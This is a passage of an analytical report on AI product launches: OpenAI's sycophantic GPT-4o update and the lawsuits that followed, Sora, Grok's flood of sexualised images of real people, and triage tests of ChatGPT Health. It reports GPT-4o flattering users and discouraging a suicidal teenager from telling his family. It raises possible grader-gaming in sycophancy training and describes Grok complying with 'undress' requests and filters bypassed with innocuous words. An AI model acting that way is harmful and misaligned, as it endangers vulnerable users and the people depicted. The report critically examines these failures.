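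OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against flattery. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI was already working on its own, so delaying the launch by some weeks might have helped if staff had used the time to finish it. An existing test might not have been enough, because much of the earlier research that Georgetown Law cites is about whether a model agrees with a user's opinions or mistakes, while the update also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

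Someone must also have the authority to act on a test's result. Under OpenAI's process at the time, a model's bad personality was not a formal reason to block its launch. The testers had only an impression to set against the numbers cited by people who favoured launching. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

The people who overruled the testers had some reason to, because the testers did not agree on what was wrong and a company that stopped every release on a hunch would release very little. But this launch was unusually easy to postpone. The update had no new name, OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle", and neither its post-mortem nor the Times investigation mentions a rival's release that determined the date. Competition seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI trained and selected the model for than on how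 many days it spent testing. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers and cut testing time before the update, but more days spent testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks would not have revealed the flattery.

### The harms alleged in court

HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that built up over months. Most of the serious allegations concern GPT-4o more generally. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH's release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

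OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also admitted, in a statement Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. The company disputes how far the chatbot causes such crises, since some users might have become ill anyway.

The available figures don't show whether ChatGPT harms users' mental health. In a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Without a comparable figure for people who don't use ChatGPT, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but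 loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than heavy use making them lonely. Even so, a company that measures success by daily visits will count many of its most troubled users as successes.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12. Of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion, five are wrongful-death claims, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. The families' lawyers argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokeswoman called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

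Florida then sued OpenAI in June, and the eight attorneys general who sued in October cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency, as Bernard and Hendrix report. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (late 2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

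### Growth targets and warmer models

OpenAI declared two "code oranges" in 2025, a level of urgency below the "code red" it declared in December. The first, in the spring, put more people and money into dealing with sycophancy. The second, in October, was about growth. Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. The message linked to a memo with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

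The complaint about connecting with users began in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. On 14 October, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o and "act like a friend" if the user wanted, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could now relax its restrictions.

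In his "code red" memo in December, Altman returned to the kind of training data that had contributed to the problems with the April update. He called for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LMArena, according to the Journal report that Low reposted. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the approach had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not carry too much weight. OpenAI has good reason to want that balance after April, but outsiders can't see how much weight it gives to feedback.

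On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered much of the warmth people had missed. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that officials also said in internal meetings that they were removing the model because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm.

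More than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o's retirement. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called the retirement "evil". Others tried to rebuild the chatbot through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Accounts like Estrella's show that the quality that made the model risky for some people also comforted others. The retirement shows little about whether OpenAI would give up growth for safety, because hardly anyone was using GPT-4o by then.

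### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish the known limitations of small updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

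OpenAI has since published test results that allow a partial check. Each row below uses a different test, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.145 (GPT-4o) | 0.052 (GPT-5's fast model, August 2025) | Lower |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 0.976 (GPT-5, October 2025) | Higher |
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 0.273 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 0.926 (GPT-5, October 2025) | Higher |
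| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.967 (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 0.901 (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | Higher |

OpenAI graded the model's answers for sycophancy and used that grade as a reward in training, so the improvement in the first row may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the grader. Mowshowitz worries in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that this kind of training will eventually produce subtler flattery that people fail to notice, though he accepts that the reduction in blatant flattery was a large improvement in the short term. In early A/B tests on real conversations, OpenAI also found 69% less sycophancy in conversations with free users and 75% less with paying users, which is harder to explain as a quirk of one test set.

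The next two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Neither test existed when GPT-5 launched, so OpenAI released a new default model three months after promising better checks without measuring two of the problems that most worried its critics. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models were handling badly, which makes the first scores look especially poor. Stanford psychiatrists working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

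By August 2026 OpenAI was testing for that too, using simulated users who continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, has no separate sycophancy result, but it reports that the share of replies breaking the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in these deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users.

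OpenAI was better informed when it made this decision than when it made the one about HH, because it looked for harmful answers rather than popular ones. It also published the conflicting result. But the card doesn't give the size of the trial, and small trials easily miss rare failures. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the rate triples, a trial of 100,000 replies has a 20% chance of containing one harmful reply or none. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model after launch and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

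## Image and video features built to spread: Sora and Grok

In March 2025 OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. They posted the results online, which showed others what ChatGPT could now do. Later that year OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-made videos, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing button to his social network, X. Both products could put a real person into an invented scene. Both companies tightened their rules only after people complained, but far more people were harmed on X.

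### A million sign-ups in an hour

About 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT in the week after OpenAI released the image generator, according to an interview with two of the company's engineering leaders, Sulman Choudhry and Srinivas Narayanan, in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers. They recalled that most of their teams at first assumed the metrics were wrong, as quoted by Willison in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*.

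On 31 March, Altman posted that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the previous hour, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025). The original chatbot took five days to reach its first million. A hundred million sign-ups in a week is about 600,000 an hour, so if both numbers are right, ChatGPT gained less than twice as many users in that hour as in an average one. Sign-ups overstate lasting growth because they include anyone who tried the feature once and left. But existing users liked it too. More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about a week, or five or six each, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. OpenAI couldn't keep up with demand and had to delay the feature for people who didn't pay.

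Rivals soon had similar products. Google released a video generator, Veo 3, in May and an image generator, Nano Banana, in August. xAI released Grok Imagine in July, and Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-made videos, in late September. ChatGPT's success gave these companies a reason to hurry, but it can't explain all of their plans, because xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been able to generate images since August 2024.

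### Sora's first weeks

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, five days after Meta's Vibes. It looked like TikTok, except that AI had made every video. Users could scan their faces and let other people put them in videos, according to iAfrica. OpenAI wanted the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Although the app was invitation-only, people downloaded it 100,000 times on its first day. Downloads later passed a million, reportedly sooner than ChatGPT's had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus*.

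The Sora app launched with safeguards. It put a visible watermark on videos, and its rules barred videos of living people who had not scanned their faces and given permission. The rules were much looser for dead celebrities and for characters from films and television. The Wall Street Journal reported the day before the launch that studios would have to opt out to keep Sora from using their characters.

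Users quickly filled the feed with famous cartoon characters, and OpenAI changed its rules three times in October:

- On 3 October Altman wrote on his blog that owners of characters would get more control, closer to the permission that Sora already required for people's faces. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, still demanded immediate action three days later.
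- On 16 October OpenAI stopped users making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., after his estate complained of disrespectful ones. It also let representatives of other recently dead public figures ask for the same.
- On 20 October it announced stronger protection for performers, in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and his union. Users had made videos of Cranston without his permission.

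Altman said in his defence that OpenAI would learn as it went. He told users to expect a very high rate of change and some missteps, which the company would try to fix quickly.

Longer testing would have made little difference to the copyright dispute. OpenAI had told studios before the launch that they would have to opt out, and it accepted the risk that they would object. It had also chosen to allow videos of historical figures, and it added protection for their families only after the launch. Cranston's case looks more like a gap in testing. OpenAI's rules already barred the videos of him, but its filters let them through, so a few more days of testing with famous actors' names might have exposed the problem.

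### Why OpenAI closed the app

On 24 March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app was to close on 26 April and the service for developers on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video inside ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. The companies had signed that deal only in December.

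As the novelty of the Sora app wore off, monthly downloads fell from a peak of about 3.3 million in November to about 1.1 million by February, according to *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch*, an article on the business site EcomCrew. The article says the app earned roughly $2.1 million from purchases in its whole life, but gives no clear source for that figure. Making video also takes a lot of computing power. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company was closing Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

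Safety doesn't seem to have been the deciding reason for closing Sora. OpenAI had announced extra safety tools for the app two days before it announced the closure, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, and it probably wouldn't have spent staff time on them if it had already judged the app too dangerous to keep. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to competition from Anthropic and Google, which led OpenAI to put its money and chips into products for businesses. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that a possible stock-market listing made unprofitable showpieces harder to defend. Competition for paying customers therefore helped close an app that OpenAI had created partly to compete for attention. OpenAI had made a similar shift during its December "code red", when it moved people from narrower products to ChatGPT.

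### What Grok allowed

The fullest record of what happened at X is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses, and the commissioner's findings draw on written answers from both companies. Together with The New York Times' reporting, they give this sequence:

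- Around April 2025, xAI let users edit images by writing to @Grok, the chatbot's own account on X. @Grok posted the result as a public reply.
- In July, xAI switched to Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit.
- On 23–24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including pictures of other people. It took users to Grok's website, where they could make the change and then post the result on X.
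- On 28 December, X and xAI became aware that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. The same day, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.
- On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.
- On 8 January, X restricted @Grok's image generation to paying users, and xAI says it blocked the account from making sexualised images of identifiable people.
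- On 14 January, xAI says it extended that block to every other version of Grok.

The commissioner found that the trouble occurred mainly through @Grok, which had been editing photographs for about eight months, though the new button attracted the attention. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, which included the button's first week, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. This fourteenfold rise straight after Musk's post suggests that publicity mattered more than the button, though some of the growth might have come anyway as users copied one another.

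### How many images

Several groups tried to count the sexualised images. They used different definitions, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million (65%) |
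| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of a sample |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or "undressed" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images. One looked for women, the other judged whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and labelled 12,995 of them sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group extrapolated from its sample and estimated that @Grok had made 4.6 million images in all. It counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, a broader definition than the Times'. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a separate collection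 of more than 20,000 images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by Oh, a researcher. Her rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, compared with an average of 200,000 in the Times' estimate.

The most quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less certain than the totals because it is based on only 101 images in the sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a middle estimate, and the images were judged by appearance rather than against a legal definition. The campaign group also didn't look at the original photographs or ask whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news'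 *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its total includes people who edited pictures of themselves. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the estimates came out.

These doubts don't change the scale much, since even the lowest estimate is more than a million images in nine days. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

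Both large estimates cover periods that began after 28 December, the day the companies say they learned of the problem. If xAI had applied its 8 January restrictions on 29 December, it could have prevented most of the images in either count.

### A risk that staff had described

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed their filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", and that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that when "adversarial hacking" produces something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately.

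Some users certainly did this, but clever wording can't account for most of what @Grok made, because users didn't need a trick to put a stranger in a bikini. X didn't announce until mid-January that it would stop @Grok from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI's policy had prohibited pornographic depictions of people, but a great many of the images weren't pornographic, so @Grok was doing roughly what xAI had allowed.

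*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a republished Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. X usually catches child abuse images by comparing pictures with a database of known ones, which doesn't work on newly generated images. A person who worked on Grok's image generator said requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.

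Siddiqui and colleagues connect this to Musk's push for popularity. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings, and Musk promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. OpenAI had relied partly on a similar measure, the rate at which users returned, when it chose its flattering GPT-4o update. The Post also reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI. That team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons, however, so its size is weaker evidence about image moderation than critics suggest.

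Several of the Post's sources are anonymous, and neither Musk nor his companies answered its detailed questions. But the Canadian findings, which draw on the companies' own documents, support the central point. xAI had written in a privacy assessment that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and didn't consider that large numbers of users might do it at once. X had assessed the older Aurora image model but didn't update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine came out.

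xAI never assessed @Grok separately. It argued that the account gave people only "an alternative means of access" to things Grok could already do. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok published its results to everyone in the conversation, whereas someone using the separate app saw them privately. This is the weakness of any rule that requires new tests only for a more capable model. xAI could leave the model unchanged and still make it much more harmful by connecting it to a social network.

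On this evidence, xAI and X accepted a risk they knew about and left the main safeguards for later. They would have learned little from more testing that staff and users hadn't already told them. The safeguards also weren't hard to build. According to figures the commissioner cites, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of its sample from late December, but in close to 10% of images by 13–14 January. The companies achieved that drop less than three weeks after learning of the problem, and they could have delayed the button for that long.

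### Regulators after eleven months

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, by temporarily banning Grok in January. The slower investigations have produced less.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case was still open on 14 October, with no finding (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, partly because X had fixed an unrelated fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images, because British law doesn't cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch, *Ofcom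 expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

In June Canada's privacy commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose no reasonable person would find appropriate. He recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show their safeguards worked. They refused, disputed the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps, but agreed to yearly outside audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner can't impose fines or order a suspension without going to court, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. In the same month IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found sexualised deepfakes still on Grok's platform.

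The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that "undress" people took effect the same week her article came out. She asks whether Europe needs the new rule or should enforce the ones it has, a fair question, since the older law already required X to assess this risk. She links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

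The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", and that Grok's standing instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean underage. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add little independent support to the Post's account. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

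### Launching first and adding limits later

Companies can reasonably argue for adding some limits after launch. Millions of users will think of things that no testing team would try, and a company that banned every doubtful use in advance would have a dull product. This approach was easier for OpenAI to defend with Sora, because it had required consent from living people from the start and, within three days of launch, promised its first big change. X and xAI had no process for checking consent. They took 11 days to restrict @Grok after they became aware of the problem, and 17 to restrict the rest.

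The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced an average of about 190 sexualised images a minute, so each day of delay meant about 270,000 more. Later limits did not help the people already shown in those images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the group's sample were still on X on 15 January, and even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. A harmful image feature is harder to undo than a bad chatbot update because the company can't delete the copies people have saved.

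The commercial results give companies little reason to be careful. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, and X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history. Neither figure shows how many people came for the sexual images, and some may have come because of the news coverage. But Grok entered the top ten of Apple's free apps during the scandal, while Sora, which protected living people better, had dropped out of the American top 100 by the same month. Sora's safeguards probably didn't cause its decline, since people seem to have tired of the app. Still, the lesson for a company behind its rivals was that weak limits could bring in users immediately, while any fine would take a year or more to arrive.

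## Health assistants launched within days of each other

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and ask questions about them. Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare. Each company put a health label on a general-purpose model rather than announcing a new one, which raises the question of how much evidence a company should have before it uses such a label. Two days after OpenAI's launch, researchers in New York began testing how well ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies. It rated about half of them as less urgent than they were, though later work suggests this figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the questions.

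### General models with health features

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT that has its own memory and extra encryption. Users can link Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and, in the United States, their medical records. OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in this space. The announcement does not describe a separate medical model, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the product ran on GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model. At first, OpenAI gave access only to a small group from a waiting list. It excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without giving a reason.

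Claude for Healthcare is mainly for hospitals, insurers and health start-ups. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* lists connections to Medicare's coverage rules, diagnosis codes and the US register of healthcare providers. A smaller consumer part lets US subscribers on the paid Pro and Max plans connect their own records. Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems* reported that the product included models trained specifically for healthcare. But Anthropic credits improvements in Claude's general intelligence and names only Claude Opus 4.5, its flagship general-purpose model at the time.

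A trade event explains Anthropic's launch date better than a race with OpenAI does. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic timed its announcement for the start of the JPMorgan Healthcare Conference, where much of the industry gathers each January. Connecting a chatbot to record systems also takes longer than the four days between the two launches. Competition probably mattered more to the decision to enter the field than to the launch date. Microsoft and Amazon soon had health chatbots too, and OpenAI also sells to hospitals. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes agents, added in November, that can operate healthcare software.

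Both companies reported some testing. OpenAI said more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. It also said it used HealthBench, its own set of health conversations, in which answers are graded against criteria written by physicians. It gave no score for ChatGPT Health. Anthropic published results for medical calculations, for simulated tasks in medical record systems and for honesty. It reported no test of whether Claude can tell which patients need urgent care, though it advertised Claude's ability to sort patients' messages and pick out those needing immediate attention.

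### The triage study

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health sends people to the right level of care, a task doctors call triage. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as poor insurance, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as that a friend thought it was nothing serious. This gave 16 variations of each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses.

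Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently set the right answer for each case using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half the cases had a single right answer, and half had two acceptable ones. The table shows the results for cases with a single right answer.

| Right answer | Cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
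| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. But the 64 responses covered only two illnesses. The chatbot made this error in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

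ChatGPT Health never rated the emergency too low in a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Including those responses would have cut the error rate from 52% to 17%. It handled textbook emergencies well but had trouble with conditions that become dangerous as they develop, especially asthma. The 52% is not an estimate of how often it would miss an emergency among its users.

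In cases with two acceptable answers, adding a misleading remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%, though 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still medically acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health could have rated Black patients too low anywhere from about 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than white patients.

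Test results helped ChatGPT Health in mild cases but could mislead it in serious ones. Without them, it told 95% of people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, compared with 34% when the message included them. All five of its errors on diabetic ketoacidosis came when the patient supplied laboratory results, some of which it treated as reassuring. This matters because the product's main attraction is that people can connect their results, but five errors on one case are too few to establish a pattern.

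The clearest fault was in the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT is supposed to show when someone describes suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal blood results. Disagreement over the right level of care cannot explain that difference. Across 14 versions of such cases, only four triggered the banner.

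### OpenAI's reply and a second set of tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI told Gizmodo that follow-up questions can change an assessment, and that the product was still a work in progress and had a waiting list. The researchers had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters after a single message. They acknowledged that this kept it from hedging its advice as it otherwise might, but argued that real patients would get worse results because they often describe their symptoms badly.

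In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 cases, without the added variations, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or wording a patient might use, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two AI judges converted the written answers into letters. The table shows how often the models rated the urgency of the four emergency cases too low.

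| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Written | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's | Written | 50% |

The written answers did worse largely because they were conditional. For the diabetic patient with no test results, models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a clinician that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", which counted as an error. The models' advice is sensible for someone with a test kit at home, so the 50% overstates the danger.

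OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right, but natural wording did not reliably improve the scores. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models always recommended emergency care when they answered in their own words, but did so in no more than 24% of trials when they had to choose a lettered answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation generally improves the models' performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger test. Neither team tested a conversation in which the patient answers the chatbot's questions, which OpenAI says matters most.

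The two teams also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that physician is right, most of the 33 errors were reasonable advice. One reviewer's opinion is not much reason to overrule three who worked from guidelines, but a headline figure that depends so heavily on one illness needs more agreement about the right advice for it.

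Later models may be better at such cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk responses too low, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for xAI's Grok 4.1. The researchers tested general chatbots on different questions, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Health.

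### From a separate product to a feature

OpenAI had planned to open ChatGPT Health to everyone eligible within weeks, but it took until 23 July, and only US adults got access. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the special section, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI renamed the product "Health in ChatGPT" and let people use their connected records in any conversation.

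The change narrowed the privacy promise. In January OpenAI excluded every conversation in the Health section from training. From July it excluded only conversations that used connected records or Apple Health data, while other health questions followed the user's ordinary settings. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, points out that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't cover consumer health apps. Users therefore depend much more on the company's terms than hospital patients do.

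OpenAI had meanwhile changed the models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May, was better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. Physicians rated its answers higher than those other physicians had written without AI. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses flagged for possible factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not publish the share itself, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. Physicians tested the July version extensively before release, but OpenAI's announcement gives no rate of missed emergencies.

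### What the label promises

ChatGPT Health offered extra privacy and a way to use medical records. People may also take its name to mean that it gives better medical advice than ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI encouraged them to move their health questions there. Showing that its advice is better would require comparing the two products' answers to the same questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not include ordinary ChatGPT in their test, so the nearest available comparison is with the six general models. On the 60 basic cases in the original format, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time, slightly below the general models' average of 81.8%. Most of those models were larger or newer than GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't show that the health features were useless, but customers couldn't assume from its name that ChatGPT Health was the best product for a health question.

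OpenAI's disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment only partly addresses this. On the same launch page, OpenAI says that physicians helped shape how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician. Someone with chest tightness at midnight is likely to use it to decide how urgently they need care, despite the disclaimer.

### Where medical-device rules begin

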